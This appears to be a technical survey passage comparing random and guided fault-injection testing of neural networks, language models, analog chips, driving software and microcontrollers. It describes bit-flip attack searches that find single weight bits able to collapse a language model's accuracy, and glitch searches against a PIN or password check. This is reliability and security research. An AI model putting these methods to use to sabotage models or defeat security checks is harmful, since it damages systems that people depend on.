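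Hong (2020) argues in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* that earlier studies created "a false sense of security" by averaging over many random errors. One example is a classifier that lost no more than 5 percent accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights. Averaging can't fully explain that result. If each error had a 1.3 percent chance of being dangerous, 2,600 errors would include about 34 dangerous ones, and nearly every trial would have severely damaged the classifier. The earlier study probably used a different fault model, such as a number format in which flips do less harm. It is worth checking that the two studies injected the same faults before attributing a reassuring result to averaging.

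### Averages over bits and locations

Language models show the same concentration. In a separate experiment, Chai and colleagues fixed the bit position and ran 500 trials at each position they tested. They counted a run as a silent error if the program finished normally but any part of its output changed. Flips in low-order bits caused silent errors in under 1 percent of runs, while flips in the top exponent bit caused them in up to 24.2 percent. In an average over 32 equally likely positions, that 24.2 percent rate adds only 24.2/32, or about 0.8 percentage points.

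Sometimes an average can't be calculated because some faults produce invalid results. In the training experiment in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, faults at six of the 32 bit positions turned the model's final loss into an invalid number. A tester who drops invalid results before averaging would exclude the most damaging faults in the experiment.

Averages can also mix faults and test questions so that the damage from any one fault can't be recovered. Huang and colleagues reported that random single flips lowered accuracy by at most 4.25 points on multiple-choice tests and 5.01 points on tasks where the model writes out an answer, averaged over three models. They ran each question ten times, with a new random fault location each time, so a flip that would have ruined the model's answers to every question counted as one wrong answer. Their figures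 are good estimates of how often a random flip spoils an answer, but they don't give D(c) for any particular configuration.

The damage they measured varied with where the faults occurred. On a set of yes-or-no questions, they flipped bits in intermediate results while each model produced the first word of its answer. When the locations were random, the three models lost 3.7 to 4.7 points. When the flips were confined to one component of the last block, the projection that compresses a long list of values into a shorter one, the models lost 7.2 to 10.4 points. The second experiment also fixed the bit position, so location may not account for the whole difference.

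### Collapse in 26 of 500 trials

*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) has the clearest example of a rare but severe failure in a language model. Liu and Chen converted most of the weights of OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, to 8-bit integers. They then ran 500 trials, in each of which every bit of those weights had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text, and counted a trial as a collapse if perplexity exceeded 100. Most trials stayed close to normal, but 26 collapsed, and the worst reached a perplexity of 6,442.

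Each trial contained many flips, so the collapses could have come from accumulated damage. Liu and Chen narrowed down the flips in some of the collapsed trials and replayed individual ones in the intact model. Flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the collapse.

The traced bits all belonged to weights that multiply the same internal signal. When a weight changes by ΔW and the signal it multiplies has the value x, the result changes by x × ΔW. This signal reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same change in a weight could change the result about 30 times as much. Integer weights have no exponent bits that could make them enormous, but in this model an unusually large signal had a similar effect.

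The collapse rate also gives a rough count of the dangerous bits. If each collapse came from a single bit, and there are k such bits, then 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^k = 0.052, which makes k about 180. The model has at most a billion weight bits, so one random flip would cause a collapse about once in five million tries. Testing one random flip at a time would take about 15 million trials for a 95 percent chance of finding a dangerous bit. Liu and Chen found some in 500 trials because each trial tested many bits at once.

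They then ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models with the same flip probability. The last column below uses the observed collapse rate to calculate how often a smaller study of 100 trials would see no collapse at all:

| Model | Average flips per trial | Collapses in 1,000 trials | Highest perplexity | Chance of no collapse in 100 trials (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 858,718 | 2 | 226 | 82 |
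| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,335,297 | 1 | 153 | 90 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15,542,041 | 1 | 934 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15,660,334 | 34 | about 32,500 | 3 |

The last two models are about the same size and received almost the same number of flips, yet one collapsed 34 times as often. Llama-2-7B collapsed only once, so its rate is very uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. For three of the four models, 100 trials would probably have produced no collapses.

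The effect of a rare collapse on the average also depends on the metric. Accuracy can fall by at most 100 points, so one barely changes its average. Perplexity has no upper limit, and the worst trial of Qwen2.5-7B adds about 32 to the average over 1,000 trials. Average perplexity is therefore more sensitive to rare collapses, but it is also unstable because it depends heavily on whether the sample includes one.

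Liu and Chen also tested a method that spreads large signals over many channels, and none of the four models collapsed in 1,000 trials with it. By the 3/n rule, the collapse rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, and they warn against reading the result as zero risk. For the two Llama models, going from one collapse to none is almost no evidence that the rate has fallen. The highest perplexity is better evidence, and for Llama-2-7B it fell from 934 to 6.4 with the same random seeds.

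### Faults near the root of a decision tree

A decision tree classifies a program through a series of comparisons, starting at the root and following a branch after each one. Every program passes through the root, but in a balanced tree only about one in 2^d reaches any given comparison at depth d.

This is enough to make the average much lower than the maximum. In an invented tree with ten levels, a fault at the root does 60 points of damage, and the damage halves at each level below. The number of comparisons doubles at each level, so the damage at every level totals 60. The tree has 1,023 comparisons and a total damage of 600, an average of about 0.6 points per comparison. A random draw picks a comparison in the bottom two levels about three times out of four.

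The malware detectors that Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues tested follow this pattern. Across two types of decision tree, a fault at the root lowered recall by 19.5 points on average and by 60 at most, while faults below depth ten had almost no effect on average. In one tree, the worst fault cut recall by 60.1 points, but just over half of the 3,910 faults changed both recall and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 points.

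That tree has 115 parts, which works out to 34 faults per part: two for an output fixed at one value or the other, and 32 for the bits of the stored threshold. The root accounts for less than 1 percent of the faults. A random sample of 100 faults would contain about four that lower recall by 5 points or more, close to the true share of 3.9 percent, but it would have a 42 percent chance of containing no root fault.

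Minimising average damage can lead an engineer to protect different parts of a model than minimising worst-case damage would. Suppose one part of a detector has a single fault that lowers its score by 60 points and 33 that have no effect, while another part has 34 faults that each lower it by 3 points. Protecting the second part reduces the average more, because its faults total 102 points, but it leaves the 60-point fault in place. Protecting the first part removes that fault and leaves a worst case of 3 points, if no fault elsewhere in the detector does more damage. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues treat these as separate problems, minimising expected damage for random defects and the largest remaining damage for an adversary who can choose the fault.

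## What happened when random and guided testing were compared?

A fair comparison runs random and guided testing on the same system, with the same fault space, the same measure of damage and a similar number of trials. If the two methods inject different kinds of faults, a gap between their results may come from the faults rather than from how the testers chose them.

### Small errors on analog chips

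Compute-in-memory chips do their arithmetic inside the memory that holds a network's weights. Each weight is stored as the conductance of one or more devices in a grid. Input voltages are applied to the rows, each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along the columns. This saves energy because the weights don't have to be moved to a separate processor, but no device ends up with exactly the intended conductance. A procedure called write-verify limits the error by writing a value, reading it back and correcting it until it is close enough.

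Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, asked how much damage the remaining errors can do if each weight may be off by up to 0.03 in either direction. Every weight may be wrong at once. If W stands for the weights and ΔW for their errors, the problem is to choose ΔW so as to

minimise the number of test images that W + ΔW classifies correctly, subject to |ΔW| ≤ 0.03 for every weight.

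Gradient descent can't work on this count directly. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every classification as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a sum of margins, one for each image:

margin = max(score of the correct class − highest score of any other class, 0).

The margin shrinks smoothly as the network approaches a mistake and reaches zero when it makes one. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would reward correct answers, so that is presumably a misprint.) The search then minimises

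c × (sum of margins) + (largest error − 0.03).

A larger c puts more emphasis on causing mistakes and less on keeping the errors small. Yan and colleagues used a binary search to find the largest c for which gradient descent kept every error within 0.03.

For comparison, they also made 100,000 random runs on each network, drawing a new error for every device each time. The table gives the greatest damage that each method found, in percentage points of accuracy:

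| Network and images | Accuracy without errors (%) | Random: greatest damage | Search: greatest damage | Random: hours | Search: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.12 | 1.78 | 91.77 | 15 | 0.1 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31 | 25.19 | 81.04 | 45 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14 | 6.37 | 95.14 | 90 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23 | 39.90 | 65.23 | 240 | 1 |
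| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75 | 25.77 | 69.75 | 3,850 | 48 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59 | 5.16 | 71.53 | 5,230 | 64 |

LeNet's error rate never rose above 2.7 percent in the random runs, but the guided search found faults of the same permitted size that raised it to 92.7 percent. The random column shows the worst of 100,000 runs, so the average damage was smaller.

Both methods used the same networks, images and limit on each error, so differences in the faults can't explain the gap. The search's advantage didn't come from more computing time either, since the random runs took at least 80 times as long.

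### Would more random runs have helped?

Some arithmetic suggests not. Suppose one output of a network adds up 1,000 inputs of equal size x, each multiplied by a weight with an error of up to 0.03. If every error pushes the output the same way, it moves by 1,000 × 0.03x = 30x. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.03 and 0.03, most of them cancel, and the output typically moves by only

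√1,000 × 0.03x / √3 = 0.55x.

The coordinated errors have about 55 times the effect of random ones. To reach even half that effect, a random run would have to land 27 standard deviations from the mean, which no feasible number of runs would produce.

The errors the search found in LeNet look coordinated in this way. About 65 percent of the weights had either no error or the maximum of 0.03. The damaged network assigned most images to a single class, and its average confidence was higher when it was wrong (0.90) than when it was right (0.47).

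On a real chip, however, nobody chooses the errors. If 100,000 random runs produce no collapse, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 chips in 100,000 would collapse. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) restate the worst-case result but concede that worst-case configurations "may be exceedingly rare" and hard to use as a design target. They prefer a measure based on the worst few percent of random runs.

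That reassurance depends on errors being independent from device to device. Yan and colleagues also make this assumption, although they note that fabrication defects are correlated across a chip. They suggest testing the accuracy of every finished chip in safety-critical uses. This is sensible because the test measures each chip's actual errors and requires no assumption about their distribution.

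Each search result is the worst case found, which may not be the worst possible, and a faster method soon found a worse one for ConvNet. Yan, Hu and Shi (2023) describe this method in *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*. It repeatedly moves every weight by a fixed step in the direction the gradient indicates is worse, until the errors reach 0.03. This brought ConvNet's accuracy down to 1.51 percent, compared with 4.27 percent for the first search. They explain that the first search needs a lot of tuning and that the earlier value may not have been its best. The faster method did less well on LeNet, leaving accuracy at 11.31 percent, compared with 7.35 percent for the first search. On ResNet-18, the first search had already reduced accuracy to zero.

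The two kinds of testing also give different results for repairs. The 2022 study cites earlier work in which write-verify kept the average loss of accuracy below half a percent. Keeping the worst loss the search could find within about 5 points required lowering the limit on each error from 0.03 to 0.009 for LeNet, 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 for ConvNet, which would make programming the chips much slower.

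Yan and colleagues also tried training the networks to tolerate errors. Training with random errors raised the lowest accuracy the search could find from 4.27 to 63.71 percent for ConvNet, but only from 0 to 3.57 percent for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. Training with searched errors raised the same two figures to 67.09 and 7.41 percent, and raised LeNet's from 7.35 to 98.26 percent. However, LeNet may have become resistant to that search in particular, because Yan and colleagues used the same search to generate the training errors and to measure the improvement.

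### Finding the dangerous moments of a drive

In driving software, a fault that is harmless in most camera frames can cause a crash in a few. In 2019, Jha and colleagues built DriveFI, a guided search for such faults. They worked with two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0, and ran the guided search on Apollo in three simulated city drives of 2,400 frames each.

Simulating one fault took about nine minutes, so Jha and colleagues used a Bayesian network to predict a fault's effect faster. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with a probability distribution for each variable given its causes. The variables include what the software perceives around the car, the car's speed and position, and the throttle, brake and steering commands. The researchers took the arrows from the design of the driving software and repeated the network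 over three consecutive time steps. Each variable follows a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of its causes. They fitted the weights to simulated drives, some without faults and some with random faults.

The search then went through these steps:

1. Simulate the drive once without faults and record every variable in every frame.
2. For one frame and one fault, set the affected variable to its false value and keep the recorded values of everything the fault can't influence.
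3. Use the network to estimate the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle one step later.
4. Calculate the stopping distance from the equations of motion, and use it to update the car's safety margin.
5. Flag the fault if this margin was positive before it and is zero or negative after it.
6. Run every flagged fault in the full simulator.

Step 2 treats the false value as an intervention by cutting the network's arrows into the affected variable. The software normally accelerates when the road is clear, so with the arrows left in place, a high throttle command would count as evidence of a clear road. That inference would be wrong because a fault can raise the throttle whatever the road looks like.

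The search flagged 561 faults, and 460 of them (82 percent) caused a hazard in the full simulator. A hazard meant that the car came within a metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or left its lane. About 95 percent of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian.

All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames. One drive had none, because the other vehicles stayed out of the car's lane. In the other two, many of the dangerous frames came when the software first detected a pedestrian or when the car began to brake. Others came on bends with no vehicle to follow, because the car then depended on the lane markings.

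### Should 5,000 random faults have found a hazard?

Jha and colleagues contrast these results with 5,000 random injections, made over several weeks, that produced no hazards. How surprising this is depends on the size of the guided search's fault space. The paper describes a list of 98,400 faults, which is 41 fault types times the 2,400 frames of one drive. The search covered three drives, so the space had 295,200 faults. The paper's percentages support this reading. It reports that 0.20 percent of faults were flagged in one drive and 0.36 percent in another. If each drive had 98,400 faults, that is about 551 flagged faults, which matches the total of 561 after allowing for rounding.

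If all 5,000 random injections had been uniform draws from that space, the expected number of hazards would be

5,000 × 460 / 295,200 = 7.8,

and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 2,400. The true expectation could be higher, because nobody simulated the unflagged faults and some of those may be hazardous too.

The random injections therefore almost certainly came from outside the guided space, and the paper confirms this for many of them. At least 2,400 flipped bits in graphics-processor instructions, in DriveAV rather than Apollo and on motorways rather than city streets. If the other 2,600 had all been drawn uniformly from the guided space, they should have hit about four hazards, with a 1.7 percent chance of hitting none. If only half had been, the expected number would be two and the chance of hitting none would be 13 percent.

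Some of the random tests used the same 41 fault types, and Jha and colleagues report no hazards from those tests either. They don't give the number of runs, so we can't tell whether that result is surprising. When random testing did produce hazards, the faults lasted for many frames. In one case, full throttle for 30 frames in a row left the car too little time to stop.

The 460 confirmed hazards provide a better measure of how much the guidance helped. They make up 82 percent of the faults that the search selected but only 0.16 percent of the fault space, so hazards were about 500 times as common among the selected faults as in the whole space. This estimate assumes that the search missed no hazards. Testing a random sample of the unflagged faults would check that assumption and make up for the missing comparison between random and guided testing.

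The claimed saving in time needs a similar correction. Jha and colleagues estimate that an exhaustive test would take 615 days. They divide this by the "less than 4 hours" that the guided search took, which gives a speed-up of 3,690 times. But the 615 days cover one drive, and three drives would take 1,845 days. The 4 hours cover only selecting the faults, and simulating the selected faults took another 54 hours.

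Neither figure seems to include the random-fault runs that supplied training data. The paper describes 20 to 50 runs for each fault. If that means each of the 41 fault types, at nine minutes a run, the training data took between 5 and 13 days. The whole procedure would then be roughly 120 to 245 times faster than an exhaustive test, though the speedup would be smaller if each drive needed its own training runs. The saving is still large, but the advertised 4 hours leaves out much of the work.

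### Equal numbers of trials

Lentini, Fardo and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *InjectV*, though they tested a short PIN-checking program rather than an AI model. The program ran on a simulated processor, in several versions with different built-in protections. Each fault temporarily corrupted bits in a register or in memory at one moment of the run. A trial counted as a violation if, for example, the program accepted a wrong PIN or allowed extra attempts.

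To guide the search, the researchers recorded a normal run of the program and, where useful, a second run that took a different path. For example, one run might use a correct PIN and the other a wrong one. They then injected faults only in places where a small change could alter the outcome, including the first point where the two runs diverged. The random tests sampled times and locations uniformly from the whole fault space. Each method had 46,067 trials, with the same mix of register and memory faults.

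The guided trials produced 48 violations and the random trials produced 2. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a split at least this uneven in favour of guided search would be about one in a trillion. The size of the advantage is less certain because the random trials produced only two violations. Lentini and colleagues report a factor of 24, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 200.

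Lentini and colleagues counted violations but didn't measure how severe they were. Each trial either violates the security rule or doesn't, so a single violation from a random fault is enough to show that a program is vulnerable. The guided search averaged about 5,000 candidate faults per version of the program, which implies about nine versions. Random testing produced two violations, which can have exposed at most two versions, so a tester relying on it would have found nothing wrong with at least seven versions after thousands of trials each. The guided search found a similar number of violations in every version.

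A much smaller test on scheduling software for language models gave a similar result. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the 20 top-ranked single-bit faults for each of two effects. They found 5 that garbled the output and 10 that at least doubled the response time, while random samples of 20 faults included none that did either.

### Single bit flips in language models

Separate studies tested random and guided faults in the weights of language models. Huang and colleagues tested random faults in three models, which averaged 59.2 percent over 13 tests without faults. When one random bit of a weight flipped while the models read the prompt, the average fell to 57.7 percent. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the average fell from 61.2 to 59.3 percent.

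Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, searched for the single most damaging bit in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. For each weight, they multiplied the size of the gradient by the largest change a single bit flip could make, considering only flips that kept the weight within the normal range for its layer. They then flipped the 100 highest-scoring candidates one at a time and measured accuracy on 100 questions. They reported the best of three searches.

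With weights in bfloat16, the search found a bit in every model that took accuracy to zero on both tests. One test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which the models had scored 53 to 77 percent. The other asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the models had scored 83 to 96 percent. Depending on the model and test, between 7 and 62 of the 100 candidate bits were each enough to push accuracy below random guessing.

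A model that scores 0 out of 100 could still have a true accuracy of up to about 3 percent, so the worst-case damage is close to total in all seven models. Allowing flips that push a weight outside its normal range could only add dangerous bits.

The results for 8-bit integer weights were more mixed. When the search was limited to these weights, a single flip brought accuracy below guessing in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test. The search found no such flip on either test for Gemma3-12B, where its most damaging sequences took five and seven flips and left accuracy at 4 and 43 percent.

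Random testing would rarely hit the bits that this search found. Qwen3-14B has about 14.8 billion weights of 16 bits each, and 40 of the candidates were critical on MMLU. Random flips would hit one of those 40 about once in 6 billion tries. The model must have other dangerous bits, because the search tested only 100 and left out flips that make a weight enormous.

Guided searches can miss such bits too. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier gradient-based search that flipped only sign bits. After 500 flips, the model Qwen-1.8B still scored 94 percent on the film reviews. Their own search, which could flip bits in any position, reduced the same model's score to zero with one flip.

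Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, compared five selection methods directly. They took the top 64 bits from each method in each of three models, with the affected weights in 8-bit integers, and flipped them one at a time. The first two methods are the rankings by Galil and colleagues, which use either the weights alone or one pass on a random input. The other three, known as GDF, AB and PBS, use real text. The table gives the number of bits, out of 64, that removed at least a tenth of a model's accuracy on MMLU questions, with those that removed at least half in brackets:

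| Model | Weights alone | One random pass | GDF | AB | PBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 (0) | 12 (0) | 5 (1) | 64 (1) | 4 (0) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 5 (3) |
| Mistral-7B | 1 (1) | 13 (12) | 1 (1) | 63 (62) | 45 (44) |

No method was best on every model. AB did the most damage in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B but found no harmful bits in Gemma-2-2B, where only PBS found any. A tester who used one of the other four methods would have reported that Gemma-2-2B could withstand any single flip. However, these methods were designed to choose sets of bits to flip together, so a bit that does little alone may still matter in combination.

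### Why the random and searched scores can't be subtracted

The 57.7 percent that Huang and colleagues measured and the zero that Guo and colleagues found come from different experimental setups, so the difference between them can't be taken as the gap between average and worst-case faults. Guo and colleagues did not test any of the three models behind the 57.7 percent. Huang and colleagues used float16 weights, while Guo and colleagues used bfloat16 and 8-bit integers, and the number format affects how much harm a flip can do. The random flips could also change a weight to any value, while the searched flips had to keep it within the layer's normal range.

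The studies also differ in how they score a broken model. Guo and colleagues require the model's output to match the correct answer exactly, so a model that produces nonsense scores zero. If scoring instead depends only on which of the four permitted answers the model ranks highest, a model that has lost all its ability still scores about 25 percent by chance.

This explains why all 64 AB bits in the table above damaged Llama-2-7B, but only one removed half of its accuracy. The model originally scored 47.1 percent, so falling to the 25 percent expected from guessing is a relative loss of only 47 percent. Other measurements by Wang and colleagues show severe damage. For 60 of the 64 bits, the model's preferred output was something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90 percent of the questions, and for 61 of them its perplexity rose from 8.4 to over 1,000.

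They then flipped the same 64 bits in three models built on Llama-2-7B that answer questions about images. These questions have no fixed list of answers to guess from, and each of the 64 flips removed at least half of the accuracy.

The random and searched results overlap most closely on GSM8K, which also has no answer options. Guo and colleagues flipped bits that they had found using MMLU and tested the models on GSM8K. Accuracy fell from 62 percent to zero in Qwen3-8B and from 23 percent to zero in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Random weight flips lowered accuracy on the same test by about 2 points in the three models tested by Huang and colleagues. A difference that large is unlikely to come from the choice of models alone, but its exact size means little without results for random flips in the same models. Guo and colleagues could get those results for Qwen3-8B by flipping a few thousand random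 bits and scoring the answers in the same way.

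## How is the search done, and what does it cost?

The cost of a worst-case search is roughly

configurations tried × cost of one evaluation on the test set.

Testers can reduce either factor, but every shortcut creates a way to miss the worst configuration.

### Counting the configurations

When exactly k of n components fail, and each can fail in only one way, the number of configurations is

n choose k = n! / (k! × (n − k)!).

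A robot with 12 leg joints has 12 possible single failures, 66 pairs and 220 triples. With at most three faults, there are 299 configurations, including the healthy robot, and a tester could simulate them all. If a failed joint can either lock or go limp, each set of k failed joints gives 2^k configurations, and the total rises to 2,049.

A neural network's memory has far more places for a fault. Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, tested DenseNet121, an image classifier with about 58 million stored bits. The table shows how long an exhaustive search of that memory would take if each evaluation lasted a thousandth of a second:

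| Bits flipped | Configurations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 million | 16 hours |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 53,000 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1 trillion years |
| 14 | about 10^98 | about 10^87 years |

Abumandour needed a median of 14 bit flips to cut DenseNet121's accuracy from about 85 percent to the 10 percent expected from guessing, and did so without searching the 10^98 possible sets of 14 bits. An exhaustive test of single flips in three smaller models had shown that the harmful bits cluster in short stretches of memory. These stretches hold values such as biases, which the models store with more bits than ordinary weights. Abumandour then flipped random bits inside those stretches, over 500 runs. A carefully chosen set of bits might be smaller.

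A thousandth of a second is also a low estimate. The running times in *TreeFI* work out to about 0.07 seconds per weight fault for the small classifier ResNet8 and 1.2 seconds for the larger DeiT-Tiny. DeiT-Tiny has about 5.7 million weights of 32 bits each. At 1.2 seconds per fault, testing every single-bit flip would take nearly seven years, and testing every pair of flips would take about 600 million years.

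Testers often save time by searching on a few hundred test examples and measuring only the final configuration on the whole test set. The configuration that looks worst on a small sample ranks worst partly by chance, so the sample tends to overstate its damage. The final measurement should therefore exclude the examples used in the search.

### Adding one fault at a time

Greedy search takes about k × n trials to choose k faults from n candidates, because it tests every remaining fault at each of its k steps. Choosing 14 flips among 58 million bits takes about 812 million trials, which is still a lot of computation but no longer impossible.

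*On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning* (2026) used this method on a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence using two tables of probabilities. At each step, the researchers flipped the candidate bits in both tables one at a time, recalculating accuracy and restoring the bit after each flip. They then made the most damaging flip permanent. After the most sensitive values had changed, further flips had little effect.

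Greedy search comes with a guarantee if damage meets two conditions. Damage is monotone if adding a fault never reduces it. It is submodular if a fault never adds more damage to a larger set of faults than to a smaller set within it. In symbols, for any set S contained in a set T, and any fault x outside T,

D(S + x) − D(S) ≥ D(T + x) − D(T).

Suppose both conditions hold and the search has reached damage G. Adding all k faults of the worst set would bring the damage to at least W(k). By submodularity, their separate contributions add up to at least W(k) − G, so at least one of them contributes (W(k) − G)/k or more. The greedy step picks the best fault available, so it closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps,

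greedy damage ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × W(k).

*Approximate Submodularity and Its Implications in Discrete Optimization* (2019) gives the guarantee in this form. It is 75 percent of the worst case for two faults, 70 percent for three and 65 percent for ten, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, as the number of faults, k, grows. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) credits the theorem to a 1978 paper by Nemhauser and colleagues. According to *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no method that runs in polynomial time can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the worst case for every such function unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

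Greedy search can do very badly when damage isn't submodular, as it did with the six sensors. Losing B does no damage while A works but does 60 points of damage once A has failed, so the greedy search stopped at 4 points, less than 7 percent of the true worst case. An engineer who wrongly assumed submodularity would apply the 75 percent guarantee and conclude that the worst case was at most 4/0.75, or about 5.3 points.

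This is a serious limitation because backup components are a standard way to make a system safe, and whenever one component backs up another, the second failure does more damage than the first. Adding faults two at a time would find A and B after 15 trials, but each step then takes about n²/2 trials, and if a component has two backups, faults would have to be added three at a time. A remedy that takes fewer trials is to list the groups of components that back each other up and treat the loss of each whole group as one candidate, though this works only for backups the engineer knows about.

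Damage is also not always monotone, since adding a fault can reduce it, as when a second sign flip partly cancels the first. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee for such cases. If adding faults always leaves at least a fraction m of the damage in place, greedy search reaches at least m(1 − 1/e) of the maximum, or about 51 percent when m is 0.8. The damage must still be submodular, so this result doesn't help with backups.

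### Ranking by gradient, then measuring

For a neural network, a tester can estimate the effect of every flip without trying each one. The gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss changes as each weight changes, so

change in loss ≈ gradient × change in the weight.

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every weight. The tester uses these gradients to estimate the effect of each flip, then measures only the flips with the highest estimates.

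The best-known method of this kind is progressive bit search, which Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, introduced for image classifiers with integer weights. It repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the gradient on a small sample of images.
2. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest estimated effect.
3. Flip that bit, measure the loss and restore the bit.
4. Compare the layers and make the most damaging flip permanent.

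In an 8-bit integer, the top bit is worth 128 times as much as the lowest one, so the estimates tend to be greatest for high bits in weights with large gradients.

Rakin and colleagues applied the search to ResNet-18, which has 93.5 million weight bits and sorts images into 1,000 classes. A median of 13 flips over five runs brought its accuracy from 69.5 percent to below 0.2 percent, close to guessing. Flipping 100 random bits cost less than 1 point. The table compares the approximate number of trials that each method needs for 13 flips, taking the network to have about 20 layers with weights:

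| Method | Trials |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 7 × 10^93 |
| Greedy search | 1.2 billion |
| Progressive bit search | 260, plus 13 gradient calculations |

The search needs less computation because it measures only one bit per layer at each step. If the gradient ranks the most damaging bit second in its layer, the search doesn't measure it at that step. The ranking can be wrong because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to a weight, and a bit flip can change a weight by a large amount. Suppose a neuron with a ReLU activation outputs zero for every image in the sample. The gradients of its incoming weights are then zero, so their bits go to the bottom of the ranking. But a large enough change in one of those weights could still switch the neuron on and disrupt the layers after it.

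*Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (Levy, Benedek and Sharif, 2024) compared a shortcut, ranking bit flips by gradient, with exhaustive measurement on a digit classifier with 50,000 floating-point weights, considering only the top exponent bit of each weight. The worst single flip in the exhaustive test removed 88 percent of the model's accuracy, and the flip ranked highest by gradient removed 87 percent on average.

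Combining the top-ranked faults worked less well. Levy and colleagues flipped together the bits that did the most damage individually. The model lost 97 percent of its accuracy with 35 flips, but 93 percent with 70 and 89 percent with 140. They attribute the decline to flips with conflicting effects. Guessing among ten digits would keep about a tenth of the accuracy, so the model with 35 flips did worse than guessing, and the extra flips moved it back towards chance. In this model, therefore, more flips don't always do more damage, and ranking single faults doesn't identify the worst set.

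In a large language model, even calculating the estimates takes time. Guo and colleagues avoided most of this work in Qwen3-14B. None of their permitted flips can change a weight by more than the range of weights in its layer, which sets an upper limit on each weight's score. They skipped any weight whose limit was below the 100 highest scores found so far, so they calculated 15,569 scores instead of 14.8 billion. This shortcut still finds the 100 highest scores, but those scores are only estimates of damage.

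### Predicting damage with a learned model

Some systems have no useful gradient, and others take so long to simulate that testers want to run only the faults most likely to do damage. In either case, testers can use example faults to train a faster model, called a surrogate, to predict the damage a fault would cause. The driving study used a Bayesian network as its surrogate, and 82 percent of the faults the network flagged proved hazardous in the full simulator.

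Other surrogates save much less. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QuFIG*, trained a neural network to rank faults in quantum circuits, which carry out a computation as a sequence of operations called gates. The network predicts the damage from each type of noise at each gate, based on the gate's type, position and connections. On one family of circuits, a tester following this ranking had to inspect 56.3 percent of the gates to find the most vulnerable 16 percent, compared with 70.1 percent when inspecting gates at random. On a more varied collection, the figures were 70.6 and 75.8 percent.

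The surrogate therefore cut the number of inspections by about 20 percent in one case and 7 percent in the other. These figures don't include the work of training it. Zhao and colleagues produced the training examples by simulating faults gate by gate in thousands of circuits, so the method saves work overall only if testers use the trained network on many new circuits.

A surrogate can also cause testers to miss the worst fault. If it wrongly predicts that a fault does little damage, they never measure that fault or discover the mistake. Colucci and colleagues compared an existing guided method with random sampling. About 80 percent of the faults that the guided method chose caused errors, but its choices covered only about 20 percent of the fault space. Random sampling could reach the whole space but mostly chose harmless faults. Using some of the tests on randomly chosen faults that the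 surrogate rates as harmless would show how often those ratings are wrong.

### Searching on real hardware

On a physical device, a trial can take a noticeable fraction of a second, and after a crash the device has to be restarted before the next trial. An adaptive search uses each result to choose the next trial. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on microcontrollers running three small programs: an encryption routine, a password check and a loop. These programs are not AI models, but the search problem is similar.

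Each trial had three adjustable settings, including the time of the fault. The outcome fell into one of five classes, such as normal operation, a crash, an unintended error or the error the researchers were looking for. These classes give the search something to learn from before its first success, whereas a yes-or-no outcome would be "no" in almost every early trial.

Hossain and colleagues developed two adaptive methods, RL-Q and SOBAS, and ran each ten times per program with a limit of 5,000 trials. The table gives the median number of trials before the first target error:

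| Program | RL-Q | SOBAS |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 25 | 52 |
| Loop | 50 | 94 |
| Password check | 698 | 3,188 |

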